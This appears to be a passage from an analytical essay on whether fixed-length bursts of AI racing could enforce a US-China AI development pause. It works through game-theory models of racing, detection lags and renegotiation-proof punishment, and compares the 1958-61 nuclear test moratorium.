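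Roussel and colleagues believe that governments have grown more afraid of losing control of AI since 2023, when 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. Statements by the American and Chinese governments in September 2026 point the other way. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that Trump compared the warnings about AI to "hoaxes" and said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also said winning the competition would help to deal with the risks. China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, adds that people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead. She also quotes an analyst who says Xi wants a "serious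 dialogue" on the safety of frontier models. Some of these statements may be bargaining.

### When the threat of a race works

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out how dangerous a race has to be for the threat of it to restrain two rivals. They model the rivals as AI companies that care only about profit, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

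Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research advances. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, at a hazard rate λ that may rise with the distance above the threshold. Capability above the threshold stays dangerous even if both firms stop developing.

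Before a disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns

profit = exp(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. (α, β and g had different meanings in the earlier monthly example.) Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together, which is the benefit of speed that Roussel and colleagues leave out.

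Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. If they pace, which here means that both develop at speed g, they stay there and face no danger. With a discount rate r and a constant hazard λ, the two options are worth the following amounts for each unit of current profit:

pacing for ever: P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing for ever: R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Profits grow faster in a race, but the hazard works like extra discounting. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

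A second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race no matter what the firm does. Such a firm loses more by slowing down, because it gives up its own growth while its rival keeps growing. It races if λ is at most (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem divides the possibilities at these two cutoffs. The last column of the table is an inference from their results.

| Hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium | Use of a racing threat |
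|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race; they can't pace for ever | None, since both prefer the race |
| Between the cutoffs | Either pace or race | Can hold both firms to pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pace; permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium | Not needed |

The equilibria in the theorem depend only on current capabilities and the threshold, not on the firms' earlier actions. When the hazard rises with distance, the theorem uses the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold equally valuable. Faster safety progress raises this hazard relative to the cutoffs or leaves the comparison unchanged, so spending on safety research should make restraint easier to sustain. A government's concern for its citizens should also help. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted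 the harm to society.

A burst is therefore useful only if the danger falls within a middle range. Below that range, neither side would find restraint worth enforcing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the firms also discount the future heavily enough, permanent racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome, so no system of rewards and threats can prevent it.

### Why a harsher race is not available

Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms react to past behaviour and assume that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Permanent pacing is subgame-perfect exactly when, at every point, each firm values it at least as much as racing forever from then on. The firms can enforce it with a grim trigger. This result holds for many profit functions, not only the exponential one.

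The proof also shows that a permanent race gives both firms their lowest equilibrium payoff. A firm can always secure at least this much by racing, because the worst its rival can do is race at full speed. Under the hazard limit, racing is also the firm's best reply to a racing rival. Giving up capability would cut its profit at the rate α per unit, while the reduction in danger would be worth at most λ/(1 − g) per unit, which is no larger than α.

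In this model, no punishment with a payoff below that of racing is credible. The parties therefore can't make up for a shorter race with a harsher one, as a cartel can with a stick-and-carrot punishment, so a fixed-length burst of racing deters cheating less than Fudenberg and Koh's permanent race.

How much less a firm loses from a burst than from permanent racing depends on what happens afterwards. Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, from one of their examples, with a constant hazard of 0.9. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and each firm gets 0.400 from pacing and 0.345 from permanent racing. If both firms raced for 0.1 time units, paused until the threshold caught up and then paced, each would get 0.351. The burst would therefore lower each firm's payoff by 0.049, compared with 0.055 for permanent racing. Nearly half of the 0.049 comes from the risk of a disaster during the pause, and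 the figure assumes that both firms do stop.

### The head start

A price war leaves no stock behind, but a party that trains AI in secret keeps the more capable model.

If a firm races while its rival paces, it gains 1 − g units of capability on the rival in each unit of time. If the rival notices after a lag L, the cheater is (1 − g)L ahead by then. If the rival then races too, both firms move at the same speed, so the punishment leaves that lead unchanged.

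Fudenberg and Koh study this case by assuming that each firm sees its rival's models only when they come into use, a fixed time L after the rival built them. With a constant hazard, a firm that races from the threshold against a pacing rival, which starts to race when it finds out, gets

B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b),

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. Here 1/a is what cheating would be worth if the rival never found out, and 1/b is the value of a race between equals. The longer the lag, the closer the cheater gets to 1/a. When the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, the firms can sustain pacing only if B(L) is no greater than P. Below the lower cutoff they can't sustain it at any lag, and from the upper cutoff on they can at every lag.

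In the example, a is 2.4 and b is 2.9, so

B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4L).

The value of cheating equals the value of pacing, 0.4, when the lag L is about 0.61. At the end of that lag, the cheater is 0.30 units ahead, and for as long as the race lasts it earns 36% more than it would in a race between equals. With a longer lag, cheating is worth more than pacing even if the punishment never ends. A finite burst can't deter cheating at those longer lags either, because no credible punishment leaves the cheater worse off than a permanent race.

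The model has no natural unit of time. If the firms are as impatient as the parties in the monthly example, whose discount factor was 0.95, one unit is about 58 months, and a firm that raced while its rival stood still would increase its profits by half each year. The tolerable lag on that scale, with the other parameters unchanged, depends on the danger as follows.

| Hazard per time unit | Chance of disaster in a year of racing above the threshold | Longest tolerable lag |
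|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | none |
| 0.6 | 12% | 5 months |
| 0.7 | 13% | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 15% | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 17% | 36 months |
| 0.95 | 18% | 51 months |
| 1 or more | 19% or more | any |

A small change in the estimated danger, from 17% a year to 12%, shortens the tolerable lag from three years to five months. No government can estimate the risk of an AI disaster that closely. The tolerable lag also falls if each firm cares more about being ahead. Setting α = 3 and β = 2 has this effect without changing the value of pacing or of a race between equals, and it cuts the tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.9 from 36 months to 11.

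Unpredictable detection would help. If the rival were equally likely to detect the cheating at any moment, punishment in the example could deter it even with an average lag of up to about 1.4 time units, instead of 0.61, because the cheater might be caught before it had much of a lead. This is an argument for surprise inspections. But very slow detection can still lead to disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop but never restart, and that learn only after a random delay that the other has stopped. If firms learn this too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, even when both would stop if they could see each other.

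### What a lasting lead does to the length of a burst

Suppose the cheater in the monthly example gets both a one-time extra payoff of 2 and a lead that raises its payoff every month afterwards, during restraint and bursts. The next table adds the present value of that lead to the gain. The values are illustrative, and shared restraint gives a payoff of 1 a month.

| What the lead pays | Total gain from cheating | Shortest sufficient punishment |
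|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 7 months |
| 0.1 a month, shrinking by 10% each month | 2.66 | 12 months |
| 0.05 a month for ever | 2.95 | 15 months |
| 0.1 a month for ever | 3.90 | 32 months |
| 0.13 a month for ever | 4.47 | none |

If a permanent lead is worth only a tenth of the monthly value of restraint, the punishment must be more than four times as long. At 0.13 a month, no amount of racing outweighs the gain from cheating. The burst can be much shorter in the second row, where a stolen lead loses most of its value within two years because rivals catch up by copying published methods or hiring away staff.

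### When one side is faster

Fudenberg and Koh assume both firms have the same top speed. Two governments are unlikely to be so evenly matched, because a country's supply of advanced chips limits how fast it can train AI models, and the United States restricts China's supply.

In a variant of the example, one side can't develop as fast as the other. If both race forever from a tie on the threshold, at a hazard of 0.9, they get the payoffs below. Pacing still gives each of them 0.400.

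| Top speed of the slower side, as a share of the faster side's | Faster side's payoff from the race | Slower side's payoff from the race |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| 80% | 0.370 | 0.303 |
| 60% | 0.400 | 0.270 |
| 50% | 0.417 | 0.256 |

Once the slower side falls below 60% of the faster side's speed, the faster side prefers the race to the agreement. The threat of a burst then doesn't deter it from cheating, and if it cheats, the burst punishes the slower side. A short burst followed by a real pause would hurt both sides. If the slower side were half as fast as the faster side, then by racing for 0.1 time units and then pausing, the faster side would lose 0.033 and the slower side 0.078. But after such a burst, the faster side would do better to keep racing than to pause.

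The leading state may also have more to lose. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, catastrophe destroys whatever each state could expect from the contest, and the leader expects more. If losing control is as bad as a safe win is good, a shared race lowers the expected payoff of a state that would win 88% of the time by about 0.28, and its rival's by only 0.17. That calculation assumes that the race does not change the odds of winning. Unequal numbers of chips would change them, so the leader's larger loss from catastrophe has to be weighed against the improvement in its odds of winning.

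*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The planned comparison found no difference in behaviour between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%. In unplanned analyses, participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it.

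If governments react like this, the honest side would race hard once it discovered the cheater's lead, so the threat of a burst would be believable. The finding on risk is less encouraging, because a burst deters only if the parties respond to the danger of a race. But the experiment is a weak guide to that, since each player risked only a setback to itself, while a government would risk a disaster for everyone.

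### What would make a burst severe for both sides

A burst would have to cancel the advantages one side brings to it. The simplest step would be for the burst clause to cap both sides' computing power at the same level, low enough for the weaker side to reach. Both would then race at about the same speed, as in the first row of the last table. But a cheater with better algorithms would still get more from the same chips.

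Earlier detection would shorten the cheater's head start. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms commit to revealing their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR that works inside the company. If the evaluator reported to both governments, each would learn sooner that the other side had built a model. In the example, that could make an agreement possible where the threat of a permanent race had failed.

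The parties could also punish a cheater by sabotaging its data centres or seizing its chips. These penalties could leave the cheater worse off than racing alone would, but only if the other side knew who had cheated.

A gentler way to remove the lead would be to make the leader wait. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use to sustain pacing, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, while the leader may pause or pace. A burst clause could copy this by ending with a catch-up period in which only the side that is behind may train above the limit. If the cheater in the example had to pause from the moment its rival found out until the rival and the safety threshold had both caught up, racing for the whole lag would be unprofitable for lags of up to about 1.05 time units, compared with 0.61 under a permanent race. But the cheater would have to agree to wait, and after building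 a lead over a lag of 0.6 units, it would do better to keep racing.

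## Could the race be stopped when the burst ended?

After a burst ended, the two governments would still have the models they had trained, and the agreement would have to restart from a more dangerous position. If both then preferred to keep racing, the end date in the burst clause would do little to stop them.

### The longest burst that rivals would end

In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh use to sustain pacing, two equally capable rivals pause if their capability is above the safety threshold by no more than a distance D̄. They wait for safety research to catch up and then return to pacing. Beyond D̄, they race forever. Fudenberg and Koh don't apply this rule to punishments of fixed length, so the limits on burst length below are inferences from it.

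At D̄, pausing and racing are worth the same. A pause that starts at distance D lasts D/g, since the threshold rises at speed g. Profits stand still in the meantime, and the danger continues. With a constant hazard λ, the pause and the pacing that follows it are worth

P(D) = 1/(r + λ) + e^(−(r + λ)D/g) × (P − 1/(r + λ)),

where P is the value of pacing for ever from the threshold. The further the rivals have gone, the longer they must wait and the less the pause is worth. The value of racing for ever, R, is the same at every distance when the hazard is constant. Setting P(D) equal to R gives

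D̄ = g/(r + λ) × ln[(P − 1/(r + λ))/(R − 1/(r + λ))].

Two rivals that race from the threshold for a time T end up (1 − g)T above it. They will stop only if that distance is at most D̄, so the longest burst they would end lasts D̄/(1 − g).

In the earlier example (r = 3, g = 0.5, λ = 0.9, P = 0.400 and R = 0.345), D̄ is 0.062 and the longest burst is 0.124 time units, or 7.3 months for parties with a monthly discount factor of 0.95. Further threats could not lengthen the burst, because a rival that is level or ahead can always get at least R by racing, and beyond D̄ the pause is worth less than R.

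The earlier monthly example needed at least seven months of punishment to deter cheating, so a seven-month burst would just meet that minimum. The match is a coincidence, because the two figures come from different models that share only a discount factor. Small changes to the monthly example would also remove it, since somewhat worse detection raised the minimum to 11 months and a small permanent lead for the cheater raised it to 15. Fudenberg and Koh's example doesn't provide its own minimum, because a cheater in it that was caught early and then paused would lose out even without a burst.

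The upper limit also depends on how dangerous the race is.

| Chance of disaster in a year of racing above the threshold | Longest burst that level rivals would end |
|---|---|
| 10% | none |
| 12% | 2.2 months |
| 13% | 4.1 months |
| 15% | 5.8 months |
| 17% | 7.3 months |
| 19% | 8.6 months |

The more rivals fear the race, the more willing they are to stop it, so a more dangerous race allows a longer burst. Faster safety research also allows a longer burst, because it shortens the wait. With a 17% yearly risk, the burst can last up to 3.7 months if safety research advances at 40% of racing speed, and up to 9.9 months at 55%.

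More patient parties could stop racing after a longer burst. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the same parameters give a maximum burst of 37 months, but those parameters then imply a much safer technology, with a yearly risk of about 4%.

The pause is one of the drawbacks of a burst. At g = 0.5 it lasts as long as the burst, and at g = 0.25 it would last three times as long. Besides restoring the old limit on training, a burst clause would therefore have to stop development altogether until safety research had caught up.

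### When one side is ahead

The figures so far assume that neither rival is ahead when the burst ends, as might be the case after a false alarm. After real cheating, one side would be ahead, and pausing would mean giving up that lead as well as some growth.

This shortens the burst that a cheater would agree to end. In the example, a cheater that had raced alone for one month would pause only after a burst of 5.8 months or less. After three months alone, the limit would be 2.9 months. After a little more than five months, the cheater would refuse to pause even with no burst.

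A seven-month burst would therefore turn into a permanent race whenever one government had actually cheated. This would end the agreement, though it would not weaken the threat, since a permanent race is the heavier penalty. If the threat worked, nobody would cheat and only false alarms would set off bursts. Neither government would then be ahead when a burst ended, and both could stop, provided each believed the other had been honest.

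### Why the shape of the risk matters

With a constant hazard, the danger jumps as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold and then stays the same however far the frontier goes. Fudenberg and Koh also use a hazard that starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold. If its slope is set so that a race from the threshold is worth exactly as much as before, D̄ rises to about 0.65 and the longest burst to 1.3 time units, or more than six years on the same scale.

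The limit is so much longer because each further step now adds danger, which gives the rivals a reason to stop wherever they are. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about dangers that persist after everyone has stopped. Even a severe risk does not restrain a race unless it grows, because firms that already live with a severe, constant risk have little left to protect.

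After a six-year burst, however, the chance of a disaster before safety research caught up would be above 99%, and the rivals would pause only because continuing to race would be even worse.

No government knows which shape the risk has, and the two shapes give limits of seven months and six years. A treaty drafter who wanted the parties to stop in either case would have to choose the shorter limit.

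### How far AI could advance in a few months

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, the evaluator mentioned earlier, measured progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

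At that pace it would grow 1.8-fold in a three-month burst, 3.2-fold in six months and tenfold in a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, so after six months they would reach about 86 hours, or two working weeks.

A burst might go faster than this, because the 3.6-month doubling time comes from companies already competing hard, whereas parties to a restraint agreement could enter a burst with chips and ideas they had saved up. But a model that can do longer software tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous. Nobody has worked out how many doublings would take a model from the safety threshold to D̄, so we can't tell from these figures whether a six-month burst would be reversible.

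The models trained in a burst could also speed up later research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this is already happening. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems. According to his summary, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI systems doing research probably account for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

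In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the top speed is the same before and after a burst. If the burst raised that speed, continuing to race would become more attractive and the longest reversible burst would be shorter. The parties could counter this by restricting the new AI models to safety research, which would shorten the pause instead. Each party would then have to check what AI models were doing inside the other's laboratories.

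The governments could also agree to delete everything they had trained during the burst. That would bring the frontier back down, which never happens in the model. But a trained AI system is a set of files that a government could copy and hide, and its researchers would remember how they built the system.

### Who stops first?

Two sides that both want to stop may each wait for the other to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, published in July 2026, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger comes from developing AI and ends once both firms stop. If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, the race never passes a certain ceiling, where the profit from going further no longer justifies the risk, even against a rival that stands still. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see this and stop too.

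When news travels slowly, the first firm to stop loses profit to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. The table shows each firm's payoff per unit of current profit, calculated from the paper's formulas. It uses one of the paper's examples, in which a disaster comes after one time unit of racing on average.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Payoff from stopping first | Payoff from stopping second |
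|---|---|---|
| 0.1 time units | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| 1 time unit | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 15 time units | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Each firm would get a payoff of 10 if they all stopped at the same moment, and gets 1.2 if they race for ever. Whatever the delay, a firm does better by stopping second than first. When the average delay exceeds 15 time units, a firm gets less from stopping first than from racing for ever, so a race can continue until there is a disaster.

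That case is extreme, because the news would have to take 15 times as long to arrive as the average wait for a disaster. With faster news, the firms in this example always stop eventually, though each may hold out for a while, hoping the other stops first. When the delay is short enough, the average overshoot beyond the ceiling is roughly proportional to it.

A burst with a fixed end date has an advantage here, because neither side has to go first. With an average delay of one time unit, a firm that expects its rival to stop on the agreed day gets 10 by doing the same and only 6.9 by waiting for confirmation. (This application to a burst is an inference.)

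The date helps only if each side thinks the other may stop. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop. In the example, with an average delay of two time units, both firms can stop on a shared date if each thinks there is at least a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. Below 9%, they race until disaster in every equilibrium.

So little trust is enough because the race in this example is extremely dangerous. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1 and everything else stayed the same, each government would need to think there was at least a 45% chance that the other would also stop on the shared date. Two governments that thought the race less dangerous would need to trust each other more to end it.

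Better monitoring can make the shared date harder to keep. When news arrives quickly, a firm loses little by racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Cutting the average delay from 2 time units to 1.25 raises the necessary chance from 9% to 11%. But much faster news solves the problem by making it worthwhile to stop first.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that firms that stop can never restart, which limits how far these results apply to a burst, because a government that stopped could resume training the next week. Fudenberg and Koh are still working on the case where firms can restart. They expect that the threat to resume could support an earlier stop in some equilibria and a longer race in others.

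### What players do once both are racing

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an AI-race experiment that offers some evidence on whether people stop racing voluntarily. They recruited participants online and paired them to choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

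In each round, the two players earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who had advanced furthest by the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they tied. A winner could then lose everything. The probability of this was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

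Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The opponent's last move predicted players' choices better than the maximum risk did. Among players who had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, the odds were about 2.7 times as high if the opponent had been unsafe too.

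The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice.

At the end of a burst, both sides would have just been racing. In that situation the estimated effect is reversed, and each step *ahead* raises the odds of another unsafe choice by about a fifth. Fernández Domingos and Han do not report a test of that combined effect, so it may be due to chance. But it agrees with the calculation above, in which the leader is the side that refuses to pause.

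The players had no agreement to return to and no set date for stopping. Two unsafe players also earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, so racing together didn't punish them until the final draw. The experiment shows how racing can continue when nothing coordinates an end to it, but not whether an end date would have stopped it.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The closest historical case is the pause in nuclear testing between 1958 and 1961. In August 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to suspend testing from 31 October while they negotiated a permanent ban. They tested as much as they could before that date. In September and October the United States carried out at least 54 tests and the Soviet Union 14. The Soviet Union stopped shortly after the agreed date.

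The end date of a burst would create the same incentive. Each side would plan its largest training runs to finish on the last day, and a side whose run was late would have a strong reason to ask for an extension.

The moratorium lasted almost three years, although it had no inspections. On 16 August 1961 the US Air Force disbanded the unit it had set up for atmospheric tests. Two weeks later the Soviet Union announced it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. It carried out about 45 tests in two months. One of them, on 30 October, had a yield of about 50 megatons and remains the largest human-made explosion.

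The United States resumed underground testing within weeks, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. Its Pacific series that year, Operation Dominic, consisted of 31 explosions with a total yield of 38 megatons. Twenty tested new weapon designs, six measured the effects of explosions, and several checked that existing weapons worked. The Soviet Union began another large series in August 1962.

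Both sides thus gained knowledge that they kept. The Soviet Union also had a head start of more than seven months in atmospheric testing, because it had prepared in secret while the American test organisation ran down.

The racing stopped only in part. On 5 August 1963, 23 months after the Soviet Union resumed testing, the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which took effect on 10 October. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, which are harder to tell apart from earthquakes, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Radioactive fallout declined, but the arms race continued, and the Soviet Union alone carried out nearly 500 underground tests by 1990.

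The moratorium had no clause allowing a limited period of testing after a breach, so none of this was an agreed punishment. As in the oil price war of 2020, one side broke off openly, nobody had fixed the length of the contest in advance, and it ended with new terms, in this case looser ones.

The episode does show that rivals can stop a race even though neither can undo what it has learned. Three things made that easier than it would be for AI. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from far away, so it could tell whether the other had stopped. Public fear of fallout pushed both governments towards a ban. And both could go on developing weapons through underground tests, so the ban required them to give up much less than a full pause in AI development would.

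The closest AI equivalent would be to ban the largest and most visible training runs but leave smaller runs and research alone. Two governments might well return to such a ban after a burst. But the ban would not stop the frontier from advancing while safety research caught up, which is the purpose of the pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Because of its slow start in 1961, the United States also set up a programme in 1963 to keep its laboratories and equipment ready for atmospheric tests in case the treaty collapsed. If parties to a burst clause kept similar reserves of chips and training plans, whoever broke the agreement first would have a smaller head start, but both sides would also advance further in each month of a burst and so use up the distance D̄ sooner.

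## Would both sides go through with the punishment?

Once triggered, a punishment can fail in two ways. One government may hold back on its own because joining the race would do it more harm than good. Or both governments may agree that a burst of racing would only hurt them, and call it off. Subgame-perfect strategies rule out only the first kind of failure.

### Is racing the best reply to a race?

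In the restraint and racing table, a party does better to race when the other races, because restraining itself would give it −1 instead of 0. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, derives such payoffs from underlying costs and risks. Two countries agree to pause AI development. Each values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and they share control equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Gan chose these values for illustration.

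| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other never responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that discovers its rival's secret advance can restart its own programme or keep waiting. Restarting recovers half of strategic control, which is worth 2 if the country survives the race. Its chance of survival is 0.6, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in costs and a loss of 0.2 from the greater risk to its survival, for a total of 0.8. Since the gain exceeds this total, the country restarts, and its threat to do so is credible.

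This depends on the race not being too dangerous. With the other values unchanged, the country would rather wait if the chance of catastrophe in a race were above 53%. In the scenario on which Gan bases the model, the chance starts above that level, so the leading country would not respond to a breakout during the first 6.1 months of the pause. After that, safety research has lowered the risk enough for the threat to work, but at Gan's baseline monitoring cost the agreement can hold only until month 10.4.

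### How much time there is to respond

Inspectors also have to find a secret advance while the other country can still do something about it. Let m be the average number of findings per month while a country is cheating, and w the response window, the number of months in which a response is still useful. The chance of a finding in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater gets 1.0 after a timely finding and 3.2 otherwise, so cheating does not pay if

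m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w = 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, m has to be only 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, inspectors would catch 32% of breakouts in time, which would be enough to deter them.

But the window shrinks as the pause goes on, because the pause freezes both countries' AI capabilities while their stocks of chips keep growing, doubling every six months in Gan's main example. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power to do it with. If it is six months behind, it needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.74 months if it starts after two years.

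Over those two years, the monitoring needed to deter cheating more than doubles. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, the agreement stops being worthwhile once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start at that cost.

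Gan assumes that a country that breaks out can't stop again and that nobody can punish it later. A burst requires that stopping and later punishment both be possible. It would also hurt a cheater less than an endless race, so detection would have to be better. The next table extends Gan's calculation to milder penalties, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Cheater's loss, as a share of the loss from an endless race | Chance of timely detection needed | Shortest workable window | When the agreement stops working |
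|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 6.9 months | After 18.9 months |
| 75% | 38% | 8.7 months | After about 12 months |
| 50% | 48% | 11.9 months | After about two weeks |
| Less than 49% | – | – | It never works |

On these numbers, a burst has to hurt a cheater about half as much as an endless race would to support any agreement. But the comparison understates the value of a burst, because every finding in Gan's game is true, so honest countries never suffer an endless race by mistake. That risk was the reason for wanting a shorter punishment.

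Delay also shortens the agreement. If a country needs two months to restart, the agreement that punishes violations with an endless race lasts 10.9 months instead of 18.9. This is a reason not to spend several months gathering evidence before punishing.

### Why both sides would want to cancel

After a finding in Gan's game, both countries would do better to resume the pause, which is worth 2.5 to each, than to race, which is worth 1.0. They could therefore renegotiate and skip the punishment, a possibility Gan does not analyse. This is the main objection to a burst, because a burst is meant to end with the agreement restored, and the parties could restore it at once.

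In the earlier monthly example, the agreement is worth 15.5 to each side in normal times. At the start of a seven-month burst it is worth only 10.9, because the 15.5 is seven months away. By cancelling, each side would gain 4.7, almost as much as five months of shared restraint. The argument against the burst runs as follows:

1. After an alarm, both sides would be better off restoring the agreement at once than going through the burst.
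2. They can talk to each other, and each believes that the other would keep to the restored agreement.
3. When two governments can both gain by changing a plan, they change it.
4. They will therefore cancel the burst.
5. Each side can foresee this when it decides whether to cheat, so the threat of a burst does not deter it.

But if the threat deters nobody, the restored agreement will not hold either, so restoring it gains nothing. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, shows the same paradox in a two-round game. In the first round, two players can get 4 each by cooperating, but either could get 5 by cheating. In the second, they can settle on an outcome worth 3 to each or one worth 1 to each. If they agree in advance to choose the outcome worth 3 after cooperation and the one worth 1 after cheating, patient players cooperate. But when the second round comes, both prefer the 3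 whatever happened before. If they can talk again, they will choose it, and then neither has a reason to cooperate in the first round.

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not jointly cancel its punishments. Game theorists have defined this in several ways, which differ mainly in what they assume the parties could credibly agree on instead of the punishment.

### Punishments that only one side wants to cancel

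In an article also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) accept the argument against punishments that hurt both sides. They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and there is never a situation where both parties would prefer the plan it prescribes for another situation. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently published the same definition that year.

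A symmetric burst fails this test because both sides prefer the plan for normal times (15.5) to the plan after an alarm (10.9). Every other punishment that always leaves the two sides with equal payoffs also fails, because it either makes both worse off, so both want to cancel it, or punishes nobody. Passing the test doesn't show that an agreement is good. Racing for ever passes, because the plan never changes and so contains nothing better to switch to.

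Farrell and Maskin also define a strongly renegotiation-proof agreement. It must pass the weak test and never leave both parties worse off than they would be under another agreement that passes the weak test. Some games have no such agreement, but the repeated prisoner's dilemma has one if the players are patient, and that agreement can include full cooperation.

The punishments that make this possible hurt only one side. Suppose China cheats in the game in the restraint and racing table. China then has to restrain itself for one period while the United States races. The United States gets 2 instead of the usual 1, so it has no reason to cancel the punishment. China gets −1 and would like to cancel, but can't do so without American consent. If China refuses to restrain itself, it gains 1 now but loses 2 next period, when it has to start the punishment again. It therefore accepts the punishment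 if its discount factor is at least one half, which is also enough to deter it from cheating in the first place.

Grim trigger also needs a discount factor of one half, so allowing for renegotiation doesn't require the parties to be more patient here. Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with the general result for the prisoner's dilemma and note that it is unusual. In their Cournot duopoly, renegotiation rules out very unequal divisions of the monopoly profit. The two firms can still share it equally if a firm that cheats shuts down for a time while its rival takes the whole market.

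A one-sided burst would work the same way. The suspect would keep to the limit while the other side trained without one, much like the catch-up period that could follow an ordinary burst. In the table, a one-sided burst also wastes less than a race between both sides, giving them a combined 1 per period instead of 0.

The parties would have to know whom to punish, though they could tolerate some error. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) construct renegotiation-proof equilibria for repeated games in which the players see only noisy public signals. The suspect must also prefer waiting to racing, which is a harder condition to meet because a cheater with a long enough head start would rather race.

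The other side must want to train alone. If it feared an accident more than it valued a lead, it would rather forgive. Renegotiation-proofness has become a cornerstone of models of environmental treaties, according to *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements*, and in those models it oddly predicts more cooperation when contributing costs each country more. This is probably because a country that punishes a cheat by withholding its own contribution saves more when contributions are expensive, so it is less inclined to forgive. By the same logic, a one-sided burst would be most credible between governments that were eager to race.

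### When a burst that hurts both sides can survive

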